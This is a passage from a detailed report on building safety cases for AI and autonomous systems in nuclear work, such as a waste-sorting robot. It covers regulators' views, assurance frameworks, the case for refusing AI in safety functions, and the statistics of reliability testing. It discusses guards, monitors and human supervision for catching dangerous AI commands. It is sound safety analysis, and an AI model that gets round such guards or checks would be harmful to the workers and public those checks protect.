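ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with the existing regulatory framework. It qualified this finding, which rests on limited information and on discussions of particular applications, and is not a formal regulatory position. If a company applies to use one of these systems, an independent team will assess it, and the result will depend on the detailed design and the strength of the evidence. ONR's claim that goal-setting law suits AI rests partly on the same trials.

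So the regulators found no obstacle in principle, which is useful to a company deciding whether to spend money on development, but they did not conclude that any of the systems was safe enough to use.

The finding is also hard to extend to the waste robot, because all three systems classify or measure something rather than choose a course of action. Each performs one task, learns from labelled examples and stops learning before it enters service. ONR says that this makes some of the usual problems easier, since a person can look at a radiograph and check whether the AI was right. Several plans for untangling twenty pieces of scrap may be good, so there is no single right answer to check the robot's plan against.

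The glovebox case is closer to that problem and less reassuring. Mulvana and colleagues reported that the system, and the approach they used to define its safety, had "some incompatibilities" with the current licence conditions. They attributed this to guidance written for sites and facilities rather than small systems, so the trouble may lie in the form of the safety case rather than its substance. They said the issue needed a separate study.

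### What SACE adds for a system that chooses

AMLAS was designed mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it for systems that learn by trial and reward, using the example of a delivery vehicle navigating to a destination. The engineers cannot settle the data before training starts, because the vehicle produces its own data by trying things, and the reward formula affects what it tries. The data and training stages therefore overlap. The paper leaves a trial on a physical robot to future work. Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, also say that safety cases for such components are challenging to construct, and propose their own framework.

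SACE is more useful because its second stage is about decisions. But analysts have to know where the decision points are and what options the system has at each. The grip table has eight outcomes for one decision, and the number grows rapidly over a sequence of decisions, as it does in a HAZOP. A robot that plans its own movements also does not choose from a fixed list of options.

The safe operating concept partly avoids this problem. A rule such as "keep the arm away from the frame" applies to every plan, including plans nobody foresaw, so engineers only have to think of the frame, not list the plans. Like guards, the concept works best for hazards that depend on something simple, such as distance or force, and less well for a heap of waste that gradually becomes unstable.

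The dutyholder still needs evidence that the robot will meet the requirement to keep its distance. This could come from a guard that enforces the distance, a proof about the decision rules, or enough trials to support a numerical claim. SACE shows where that evidence belongs in the argument and makes gaps easy to see, but it does not produce the evidence. York's view is therefore mainly a way of organising the other approaches, although AMLAS adds an argument about training data that the others lack.

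### Conditions that nobody has described

SACE's seventh stage seems contradictory, because engineers have to prepare for the unexpected by describing it. Hawkins and colleagues do not expect the description of outside conditions to be exhaustive, and say that engineers can analyse only the aspects they can imagine.

The argument can be stronger than this suggests, because part of it does not require engineers to describe the conditions outside the permitted ones. They describe the permitted conditions, show that the system can detect when it is leaving them, and give it a response that limits the risk, which SACE calls a minimum risk strategy. Suppose a glovebox robot may work only within certain limits of light, pressure and humidity. If an instrument shows that the light is too dim, the robot can stop without identifying whether a lamp has failed or smoke has filled the box.

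The boundary needs a margin, as a guard's limits do. In one of York's examples, a drone can fly safely in winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour with gusts of up to 20, but its limit is set at 12. The system must also avoid switching rapidly in and out of autonomous operation when conditions fluctuate around the boundary.

This reasoning holds if an instrument can detect when the system crosses the boundary and the response is safe in any conditions beyond it. Both are plausible for a glovebox, because its operators control almost everything inside. Mulvana and colleagues found that this control greatly reduced the number of hazardous conditions they had to consider, and suggested that a later case should try a setting the operator does not fully control. Tangled waste would be one example. No instrument measures whether a heap resembles the training data, and stopping may be unsafe if the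 robot is holding up a pipe.

A more serious problem is a scenario within the permitted conditions that nobody identified. Hawkins and colleagues accept that engineers cannot list every scenario in a complex, open environment. They recommend reviews, simulation and comparison with records from systems in service to leave as few scenarios unidentified as possible. They also recommend designing the system to withstand unexpected scenarios, for example by using two different kinds of sensor.

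The can with the misleading lid is one such scenario. The light, temperature and pressure in the cell are normal, and the operational domain model includes cans. The robot is still within its operational domain, so the minimum risk strategy never starts, and the robot puts the can in the wrong box.

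## The view that autonomous systems should be kept out of safety functions

Each approach described so far leaves some errors that nobody can rule out beforehand, such as putting the can with the misleading lid in the wrong box. Another option is to refuse to use autonomous systems for any job in which people's safety depends on the system's choices being right. A dutyholder could still use AI to search documents, or to sort waste in a cell strong enough to contain any mistake, but not to shut down a reactor or cool its fuel, even with a guard around the AI component.

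The AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms* quotes a related objection from Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She criticized US Department of Energy slides that included "the elimination of human intervention" in nuclear plants, which she called dangerous. The wider argument for refusal is about safety cases as well as AI, because some critics think a safety case can make almost anything look safe.

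### The specification dilemma

On this view, AI should be kept out of safety functions whether or not engineers can completely specify the right behaviour. If they can, a conventional program or circuit will probably do the job. Otherwise, they have no complete specification to test the system against, and the dutyholder cannot finish the safety case.

Accidents with ordinary software give the second half some support. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), writes that these accidents usually come from flawed requirements. She points out that a program can meet its specification exactly and still be unsafe. Systems that learn from examples normally have gaps in their specifications, which would be mistakes in conventional software.

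But the dilemma leaves out cases where engineers may be able to specify the right answer without being able to calculate it quickly. Suppose a detailed computer model takes an hour to work out how close the fuel is to overheating, and a neural network trained on the model's results gives nearly the same answer in a millisecond. Engineers can use the model as the specification and check the network against it on as many cases as they have time for, and the network is still useful because it is faster.

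The second half is also too strong, because safety may depend on only part of the behaviour. Nobody can specify the best way to untangle a heap of scrap, but "never grip a can with more than 70 newtons" is a complete requirement. Safety cases already rely on human operators, even though nobody can specify everything an operator might do.

The dilemma is most convincing for a reactor's main safety functions, because an engineer can write down when the reactor should trip and existing equipment can trip it. The dilemma is less convincing for waste handling, where keeping a can intact may depend on recognising that it is rusty.

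### Why simple equipment is easier to justify

Another argument for keeping autonomous systems out of safety functions is that equipment should be as simple as the job allows, a rule that the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC endorse.

Suppose a pump has to refill a spent-fuel pond when the water gets too low. A float can open a switch to start the pump. The float may leak, the switch may stick or a wire may break, but an engineer can list these failures, test for them and wire the switch so that a broken wire starts the pump. A camera and a neural network could also read the level from a scale on the wall, but glare, ripples, a new coat of paint or something nobody has thought of might make them fail. Even if the camera was right more often than the float, the dutyholder would find it harder to show that it was reliable.

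The three regulators also warn that if operators install the same AI system at several reactors, one flaw could affect them all. In a complex system, the flaw may go unnoticed until it causes trouble.

Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, credits similar caution with preventing a catastrophe in nuclear weapons control systems, whose designers used conservative techniques and avoided needlessly complex software in critical functions. This is a historical judgement, and nobody can know what would have happened with more complex software.

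The simplicity rule puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the more complicated equipment. It does not ban such equipment, because how simple the equipment can be depends on the job. Sizewell B's main protection system uses computers partly because no instrument can directly measure the margin before steam forms on the fuel. Refusing to use a robot may also leave the work to a person, whose behaviour is not simple either.

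Supporters of refusal can also cite the regulators' warning that AI may be very hard to justify where its failure would do great harm. However, the regulators add that engineers may in time develop ways to verify AI for such uses, and would have to demonstrate those methods clearly. Their position therefore supports refusing autonomous systems now and reconsidering if the evidence improves.

### What the Nimrod safety case missed

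Even a complete safety case can be badly wrong. The best-known British example is the case for the Nimrod, the Royal Air Force aircraft whose loss in 2006 killed 14 people. In a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) explains that fuel leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees and caught fire. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic fire suppression. Design decisions from the 1960s onwards had put fuel close to hot pipes, and by the 1980s people were treating fuel leaks as normal.

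BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), as quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* (London Review of Books). *The Nimrod Review* found that the case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". About 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled when officials signed off the case during a PowerPoint session. The case did not address the lack of fire suppression, even though fuel and a hot pipe were close together.

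The Nimrod safety case failed largely because people already believed the aircraft was safe. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the finding that they assumed it was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so writing the case became a "tick-box" exercise. The Haddon-Cave Review also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Nimrod is therefore better evidence against careless safety cases than against safety cases in general. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them, but renaming them "Risk Cases" and having the organisation write them itself, with a major role for operators and maintenance staff.

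The Nimrod argument relied on 30 years of safe flying, but anyone who checked it against the history of fuel leaks could have seen the problem. A new autonomous system, such as a waste robot, has no operating history that could support its safety case or might prove it wrong. Its safety case therefore depends much more on what the people who write it manage to predict.

### Seven traps

ONR reprints the review's criticisms in Appendix A of its 2026 guide for inspectors, together with seven traps described by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. The examples in the table apply them to the waste robot.

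| Trap | What goes wrong | How it might happen with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Apologetic safety case | The authors explain away a problem to avoid a redesign | "The network misjudges wet cans, but the cell is usually dry" |
| Document-centric view | The aim becomes a document, not a convincing argument | The team fills in every part of a template without asking whether the robot is safe |
| Approximation to the truth | The authors leave out awkward details | The case says that all known hazards are under control, but the hazard log lists several unsolved ones |
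| Prescriptive safety case | Routine detail takes the place of an argument | Hundreds of pages of training statistics include almost nothing on rusty cans |
| Shelf-ware | Nobody opens the case again | Operators never learn which kinds of waste the case excludes |
| Imbalance of skills | People can write the case, but nobody can challenge it | Nuclear reviewers do not understand the network, and its developers do not understand the waste |
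| Illusion of pictures | An impressive diagram creates false confidence | A large, colourful chart hides a claim that depends on one small test |

The imbalance of skills may be the hardest trap to avoid with AI. Few people know both machine learning and nuclear safety well, and a dutyholder needs some of them to write the safety case and others to challenge it.

### Looking for support instead of problems

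Leveson thinks careless work is only part of the problem. In her slides, she writes that there is "always a way to argue that something is safe", whether or not it is. People who set out to prove a system safe tend to notice supporting evidence and interpret doubtful evidence in their favour, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She concludes that regulators should not certify a system based on an argument for its safety. Her testimony on offshore drilling, MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate safety arguments but do little to make the system safe.

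The bias can have a large effect without anyone lying. Suppose an unsafe robot has a 20% chance of passing an acceptance trial. The team runs ten trials and finds a plausible excuse for each failure, such as poor lighting or an unusual can. If the trials are independent, the chance that the robot passes at least one is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

If the team puts only a successful trial in the safety case, an unsafe robot has an 89% chance of producing the evidence the team needs. This is a particular danger for AI because developers often adjust a network and test it again.

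Leveson wants engineers to look for ways the system could cause harm. Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design?* (2020) reports her view that hazard analysis can find problems but can never prove that none exist. Her slides describe an analysis of an American missile defence system. It found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as its designers intended. The example comes from a supporter of the method, but it suggests that looking for danger can reveal problems that checking individual components would miss.

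Leveson's critics doubt that other kinds of regulation avoid the bias. Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a railway safety case, argued that developers choose what to show the regulator under any system. Leveson (2014) replied in *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion of a newspaper article, that following a required process involves no such choice. Chambers had already pointed out that a record of a test or review often reveals little about how good it was. Both have a point. A rule that fixed the robot's trial in advance and required the team to report every result would bring the 89% back down to 20%. But someone would first have to know which trial to require, and standards for AI are still immature.

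In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who worked on Britain's offshore safety-case rules, criticises Leveson's earlier paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). He accepts the danger of confirmation bias but says that a strong regulator deals with it by challenging the case rigorously. He found no support for her claim that offshore drilling and other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. He also cites a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Leveson has pointed to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record without safety cases, but Wilkinson thinks that detailed rules work there because one organisation runs a few similar classes of vessel. Nuclear robots are much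 more varied, so they would be harder to regulate that way.

Neither side has strong evidence about accidents, because major ones are rare and have many causes. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at York, reject some of Leveson's objections, including one that assumes developers write the safety case only at the end of a project, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

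Another reply is to build the search for problems into the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want developers to look hard for "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong, and to record how they resolved each one. For the claim that the robot recognises intermediate level waste, a defeater might be "all the examples in the training data have yellow lids". The team would then have to test cans with other lids or withdraw the claim. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), examining defeaters is one of four ways to judge a case, along with assessing its logic, its probabilities and the risks that remain. Squair (2014), in the same discussion as Leveson, goes further and suggests writing an argument for why the system is unsafe. These methods would catch many weak arguments, but they still depend on somebody thinking of the possible problems.

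In *Empires built on sand*, Downer and Ramana (2020) use the NRC's contested approval of the AP1000, a large American reactor design, to question whether anyone can plausibly assess the risk of a catastrophic reactor accident. If they are right, the problem also applies to conventional reactors, so their argument gives no special reason to keep AI out of safety functions.

AI could also make it easier to produce a convincing but poor safety case. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) criticise the use of AI to write licensing documents, which is a separate issue from using it to run equipment. They argue that licensing is meant to ensure that the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks, partly by working through the analysis themselves. People also tend to trust a machine's output, so reviewers may miss subtle errors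 in fluent text, and checking it properly could take longer than writing it. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a 2025 NASA review that found no substantiated evidence that language models can properly generate safety arguments. Their accuracy figures come from models that are now well out of date, but even a perfectly accurate document would not give a company its own understanding of the risks. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a US federal ban on generative AI in this work. ONR's 2026 guide instead allows it if dutyholders disclose it and check the results.

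### The risks of refusing

Refusing to use AI also carries risks. If people do the work instead of a robot, they receive the radiation dose. If nobody does it, the containers and buildings that hold old waste continue to decay. An ALARP argument should therefore compare the risk of using AI with the risk of each realistic alternative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site has to repack old waste in gloveboxes. Workers could do it by hand now, or an autonomous robot could. A remotely controlled robot would not be ready for five years. The unit in the table is the person-millisievert, the sum of everybody's doses in millisieverts.

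| Option | Dose from the work | Expected dose from robot accidents | Expected dose from waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, now | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Autonomous robot, now | 50 | 20 for each glovebox leak | 0 | 50, plus 20 per leak |
| Remotely controlled robot, in five years | 100 | Negligible | 150 | 250 |

The figure for waiting is based on the assumption that a leak from the old store would give workers 1,000 person-millisieverts during the clean-up. The chance of a leak is 1% in the first year and rises by one percentage point a year, so the expected number of leaks over five years is 0.15.

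The autonomous robot gives a lower total dose than manual work if it causes no more than 22 leaks over the whole job. It has to cause fewer than 10 to do better than the remotely controlled robot. A dutyholder that compared the autonomous robot only with manual work could therefore make it look better than it is.

If the dutyholder could show that the autonomous robot would cause only two leaks, the total would be 90. It might then struggle to justify either alternative, because ALARP allows it to reject a safer option only if the extra burden is grossly disproportionate. But if it knew only that the robot would cause between 1 and 40 leaks, the total could be anywhere from 70 to 850, and the comparison would be inconclusive.

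Adding up doses also leaves out important differences. A low total does not make a high dose to one person acceptable, and Guerra and Khlaaf note that many countries limit nuclear workers to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years. A regulator would also treat a small, routine dose to workers differently from a small chance of a large release to the public.

The comparison gives much less support to AI in reactor protection. Conventional equipment already trips the reactor automatically, so replacing it with AI would spare workers little or no radiation dose and would add types of failure that nobody fully understands. Keeping AI out of reactor protection is therefore easy to defend, but whether to keep it out of hazardous waste work depends on how much dose it would spare workers and how much risk it would add.

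Most of those numbers are missing. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, who think that AI may make glovebox work safer overall, give no figures. A dutyholder can measure the doses its workers receive now. It would also need to estimate:

- how often the robot would cause a leak while handling real waste
- how much dose workers would receive when they repaired the robot or retrieved it after a breakdown
- how quickly the old containers and buildings are deteriorating, and how much harm a leak would do
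- how long the work would really have to wait without autonomy.

Operators already use remotely controlled robots for some nuclear work, so it is easy to overestimate the delay. If the remotely controlled robot in the example were ready in two years instead of five, the expected dose from waiting would fall from 150 to 30, and the autonomous robot would have to cause fewer than four leaks to do better.

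## Whether dangerous decisions can be shown to be rare enough

The comparison between the robot and manual work depended on how many leaks the robot would cause, and the guard calculation depended on a similar number, the rate of dangerous commands. Supporters of conventional safeguards try to rely on only a rough upper limit for that rate, while supporters of verification try to prove that the decision rules never produce a dangerous command. York's engineers would estimate the rate from data and trials. Those who would refuse AI doubt that any estimate can be credible.

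### The regulators' statement of 2024

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC said in their joint paper that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They added that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of their safety.

A complex system can have too many internal states to test them all, but failure-free testing doesn't require that. If a system handles 2,995 randomly chosen demands without failing, this supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that its probability of failure per demand is no higher than one in 1,000. This applies to both a ten-line program and a network with a billion weights, provided the assumptions behind the calculation hold.

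Methods for AI components also exist. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) mentions earlier work that defined reliability measures for neural network classifiers, based on the probability of failure on demand. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) does something similar for language models, and distinguishes accuracy, which is a score on a particular test set, from reliability, which depends on how often each kind of demand will arise in use. Participants in ONR's second sandbox discussed a numerical target for the system that reads radiographs of welds.

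No nuclear regulator has accepted such a method for a system that chooses its own actions. In March 2026 Adelard wrote that engineers lack the knowledge and techniques to model AI failures accurately. Its route map leaves the frequency of failure out of the risk ratings, partly because the chance of failure on unfamiliar inputs is hard to estimate. The 2024 statement therefore still fairly describes the position for the waste robot, though it is out of date for narrow classifiers.

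### The testing assumptions and the robot

Failure-free testing assumes that the demands are independent, that their mix is realistic, that the program does not change, and that somebody can tell a right output from a wrong one.

If the testers count each move as a trial, the trials aren't independent, because each move rearranges the heap that the robot faces next. If it drags out a pipe and leaves two cans balanced on each other, the next few moves are all riskier. The testers could instead count each drum as one trial. If a drum holds 20 items, the robot's 60,000 moves a year empty 3,000 drums. The guard calculation allowed 52 dangerous commands a year.

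- If these occur in 52 different drums, the testers need about 172 clean drums for 95% confidence. That is 3,440 moves, almost the same as when they count moves.
- If they come in clusters of five, only about ten drums a year can go wrong. The testers then need about 860 clean drums, or more than 17,000 moves.

Nobody knows the size of the clusters before the trial. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier results in which even small departures from independence had a significant effect.

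The mix of demands depends partly on the waste, and records of what went into old drums may be poor. It also depends on the robot, because one that takes the easy items first leaves a harder heap than one that works from left to right. Two versions of the network can therefore meet different situations in identical drums. The mix can greatly change a reliability figure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If users asked four questions of the first kind for every one of the second, it would be right about 84% of the time, compared with about 62% if the proportions were reversed.

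Retraining restarts the count, even if the robot crushes its first can on move 16,000 of a 17,000-move trial.

There may also be no sure test of a right choice, because several moves may be equally good. Testers can more easily check for harm, for example whether a can ruptured, the arm hit the window or an item went into the wrong box. Instruments can detect most of these failures without anyone having to judge which plan was best. But a robot that gripped a thousand rusty cans too hard and was lucky will then look as good as one that gripped them gently. If the testers want to count dangerous commands as well as actual damage, they have to decide beforehand whether a command to push a can towards the wall counts as dangerous.

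Testers can therefore deal with many of the problems by counting drums, freezing the network and looking for damage. The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the test mix is realistic, because this depends on facts about the waste that may be unknown until the robot has sorted it.

The formula is still useful when its assumptions are doubtful. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong but recommends checking whether a claim would hold even if they were right. Suppose a supplier offers 500 clean moves as evidence that only one move in 10,000 is dangerous. Even if the assumptions were right, 500 clean moves would support a claim of only about one in 170, so a reviewer can reject the supplier's claim without arguing about the mix.

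### From 29 trials to a million years

At 95% confidence, 29 trials without a failure support a success rate of at least 90%, while about 30,000 are needed to support a failure probability of no more than 0.0001. At two minutes a move, the robot could complete the 29 trials in about an hour and the 30,000 in about six weeks of continuous running, so both are practical. Over 60,000 moves a year, a 10% failure rate would mean 6,000 failures, and a rate of 0.0001 would mean six. A 90% success rate may be enough for a component whose work a person checks, but it is hardly enough for one that acts alone every two minutes.

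Much stronger claims soon become impossible to test. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for flight controls. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

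Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined a possible shortcut, in which engineers repeatedly find a fault, repair it and project the improvement forward. They used data from six experimental programs. For one program, engineers would have to remove 23 faults before the projected failure rate was low enough, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can run each test quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. They warned that judging each answer often takes much longer than producing it. Reactor protection benefits somewhat, because real demands are rare and a simulated one takes minutes. The waste robot does not, because it makes a decision every two minutes and a physical trial takes as long as the real work.

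Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, argued in the same year that running a system without failure before deployment cannot by itself establish such extreme reliability. For example, if every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, and the system has now run for t hours without failing, the chance that it survives another s hours is t / (t + s). After a year without failure, the chance of a second such year is therefore only one half.

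*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Because of these limits, tests alone cannot justify using an AI component as the only protection against a very serious accident. The limits do not rule out the waste robot, because it has a guard and its safety case needs to show only that it gives a dangerous command no more than about once in 1,150 moves.

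### How prior evidence reduces the tests

Regulators nevertheless certify passenger aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the regulator already has grounds to believe that the software contains few or no critical faults, so the tests do not have to support the whole claim on their own. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such a belief with test results. The assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, together called the prior, and updates these probabilities after the tests. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an estimated failure probability of 1 / (n + 2) after n trials without a failure.

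Few assessors can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate. In a more realistic example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior that agrees with a partial statement like this and uses the one that gives the worst result.

Suppose a system must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and before any tests an assessor has confidence θ that it is ten times better than that. The worst prior puts probability θ at exactly 10⁻⁵ and the rest just above 10⁻⁴, where the system fails the requirement but is most likely to pass the tests anyway. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the requirement is at least

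θ(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [θ(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ].

| Confidence in 10⁻⁵ before the tests | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 57,100 |
| 50% | About 32,700 |
| 80% | About 17,300 |
| 90% | About 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

Strong prior evidence reduces the tests required from the usual 30,000 to 8,300, but an assessor who starts out sceptical needs nearly twice the usual number.

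The result also depends on what the assessor wants to claim. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, start from 80% confidence in 10⁻⁵ and find that only 1,000 accident-free demands are needed to bring the chance of an accident on the next demand down to 10⁻⁴. That chance is an average over the failure rates the system might have, whereas the table requires 95% certainty that the system itself meets the limit. A system that fails once in 5,000 demands breaks the limit, but a 20% chance of having such a system adds only 0.00004 to the average.

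For a conventional program, the prior confidence can come from code analysis, good development records and successful use elsewhere. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the method could make testing feasible for self-driving vehicles if confidence in them is already fairly high. The waste robot's developers have much less evidence of this kind. Nobody can trace its behaviour to a design, and experience with an earlier version may not apply after retraining. A proof about the decision rules would justify high confidence in that part of the robot, and a good argument about training data might justify some confidence in the rest. But there is no agreed way to turn either into a value of θ, and a dutyholder short of test time has a reason to choose a high value.

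### When the argument itself may be wrong

The calculations so far assume that the safety argument is sound. But somebody may have mislabelled the data, or the drums in the trial may have been unlike those on the site. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) work out how this doubt affects a claim.

Let p be the failure probability that the argument supports, and x the chance that the argument is unsound. If it is sound, the system fails with a probability of at most p. If it is unsound, the worst possibility is that the system always fails. The probability of failure on a randomly chosen demand is therefore at most

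(1 − x)p + x.

Suppose the dutyholder needs to claim 0.001 and has an argument for 0.0001, ten times better. Then x can be no more than

(0.001 − 0.0001) / (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0009,

so the dutyholder must be about 99.91% confident in the argument. With 99% confidence, which most engineers would consider high, it could claim only about 0.01. To claim 10⁻⁵, it would need more than 99.999%, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe an expert who professed to be that sure.

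The requirement is even stricter for an argument with many steps. If ten separate sub-claims must all be true and the dutyholder divides the permitted doubt equally among them, each needs about 99.991% confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies similar calculations to an argument that an AI system could not help with cyberattacks, and describes the confidence required in the individual claims as extremely difficult to achieve.

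Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts to judge a safety-critical system. Three thought it very unreliable. The other nine were about 90% confident that it failed less than once in 100 demands, but the small chance they gave to much higher failure rates raised the average to one in 100, leaving no margin.

Two of the three authors had taken part in the British expert study of safety-critical computers. The study group wanted to supplement ALARP with a second principle, that a dutyholder should be as confident as reasonably practicable that its claim is true. Nobody had adopted the idea by 2007.

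The worst case is unrealistic. An unsound argument does not mean that the robot will crush every can, and early trials would expose a robot that did. Bishop and colleagues therefore replace certain failure with q, an upper limit below 1 on the probability of failure when the argument is unsound, which gives (1 − x)p + xq. If the dutyholder is 90% confident in an argument for one dangerous move in 100,000, x is 0.1 and p is 0.00001.

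| What it can show if the main argument is wrong | Failure probability it can claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 0.1 |
| No more than one dangerous move in 100 | About 0.001 |
| No more than one dangerous move in 1,000 | About 0.0001 |

Strengthening the main argument to one in a million would hardly change any of these figures. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) concludes that evidence for even a modest fall-back claim can strengthen what a dutyholder can say about early operation. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) adds that this explains why regulators like to see evidence that would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain.

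The fall-back must not share the main argument's weakness. About 3,000 clean moves would support a fall-back claim of one in 1,000, but if the trial drums were unrepresentative, this claim and the main one could fail together. A gripper motor too weak to crush a can gives protection that does not depend on the mix of drums. Physical limits are therefore worth including even when the evidence about the robot's decisions looks strong.

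The formula needs a value for x, and nobody has one for nuclear AI. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims proved wrong, and by how much. Conventional nuclear engineering and aviation have decades of records to search, but there are almost none for autonomous nuclear robots.

### Simulation and deliberate search

If a computer can simulate a move in a tenth of a second, it can run 30,000 of them in 50 minutes and repeat them after every retraining. This would solve the problem of time, but the results would still describe only the robot's behaviour in a simulated cell, where cans rupture and cables snag only as the programmers have specified. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a long run without failures may mean only that the test generator never produces the inputs that cause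 them. An assessor needs separate evidence to rule this out, such as trials of the same grips on real rusty cans.

Simulation is also more efficient if engineers concentrate on the difficult cases. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that ordinary random sampling tends to miss rare failures, and recommends importance sampling, in which engineers test risky situations more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. In a simplified example, suppose one move in 1,000 involves a rusty can snagged on a cable, and the robot fails only in that situation, one time in ten. Random testing would need about a million moves to produce 100 failures. If the engineers simulate only snagged cans, they need about 1,000 moves, and can then calculate

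0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 failures per move.

The saving is real, but the answer depends on the figure of one in 1,000. If snagged cans are ten times as common as that, so are the failures. The calculation also leaves out any dangerous situation that nobody thought to simulate.

Engineers can also search for failures without estimating how often they occur, for example by having a program vary the angle, lighting and rust to look for a combination that makes the simulated robot crush a can. A single crushed can disproves a claim that the robot never crushes one, and shows designers what to fix. If the search finds no failure, an obvious defect is less likely, but the result applies only to that search method and amount of effort, and it does not give a failure rate.

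The nuclear examples from 2025 and 2026 leave large gaps in the evidence. AI controlled a simulated reactor in the Prometheus project and a rod in a real reactor at Purdue, but the Purdue announcement gave no error rate. The obstacle tests by Benjumea and colleagues came closer to a deliberate search, and they are good evidence about similar obstacles. The route-completion figures from Abeywickrama and colleagues are only as accurate as the probabilities engineers put into the model. The 80% detection rate for waste sorting in the British sandbox does not show how often a robot would make a dangerous choice when handling the items.

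### What would settle it

The most useful result would be a correct prediction of the rate of dangerous commands. Before a trial, the dutyholder would freeze the network, define a dangerous command, use site records to justify the mix of drums and publish an upper limit on the rate. Instruments independent of the robot would count the dangerous commands, and the dutyholder would report every trial, including the failures. The robot would then work on real waste behind a guard, and the dutyholder would compare the rate in service with the prediction.

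Suppose the prediction was no more than 52 dangerous commands a year. If 80 occurred in the first year, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, assuming the commands were independent, and the dutyholder would have to find out which assumption had failed. A count below 52 would support the claim for this robot and this waste. One success would not establish the method, but if predictions held for several robots, at different sites and after retraining, regulators would have a basis for estimating x, and assessors for setting their prior confidence in the next robot. Repeated failures in conditions that matched the trials would support the case for keeping such systems out of safety functions.

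The Auto-SAS project at Oldbury could provide an early test, since its developers plan to run the system without radioactive material before demonstrating it on real waste. Even a good result would support only a modest claim, perhaps that the system makes one dangerous decision in hundreds or thousands. If a protection system must fail less than once in ten million demands, no practical trial could show that it does, and the dutyholder would still need a second, different system.

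## Whether human supervision can count as a safeguard

An operator who can stop the waste robot when it chooses badly could serve as the second, different system that the safety case needs. Nuclear safety cases already rely on people in similar ways, but the dutyholder has to show that the person can do the job. That is much harder to show when the person is supervising an autonomous system, especially if they have only seconds to react.

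### How a safety case credits a person today

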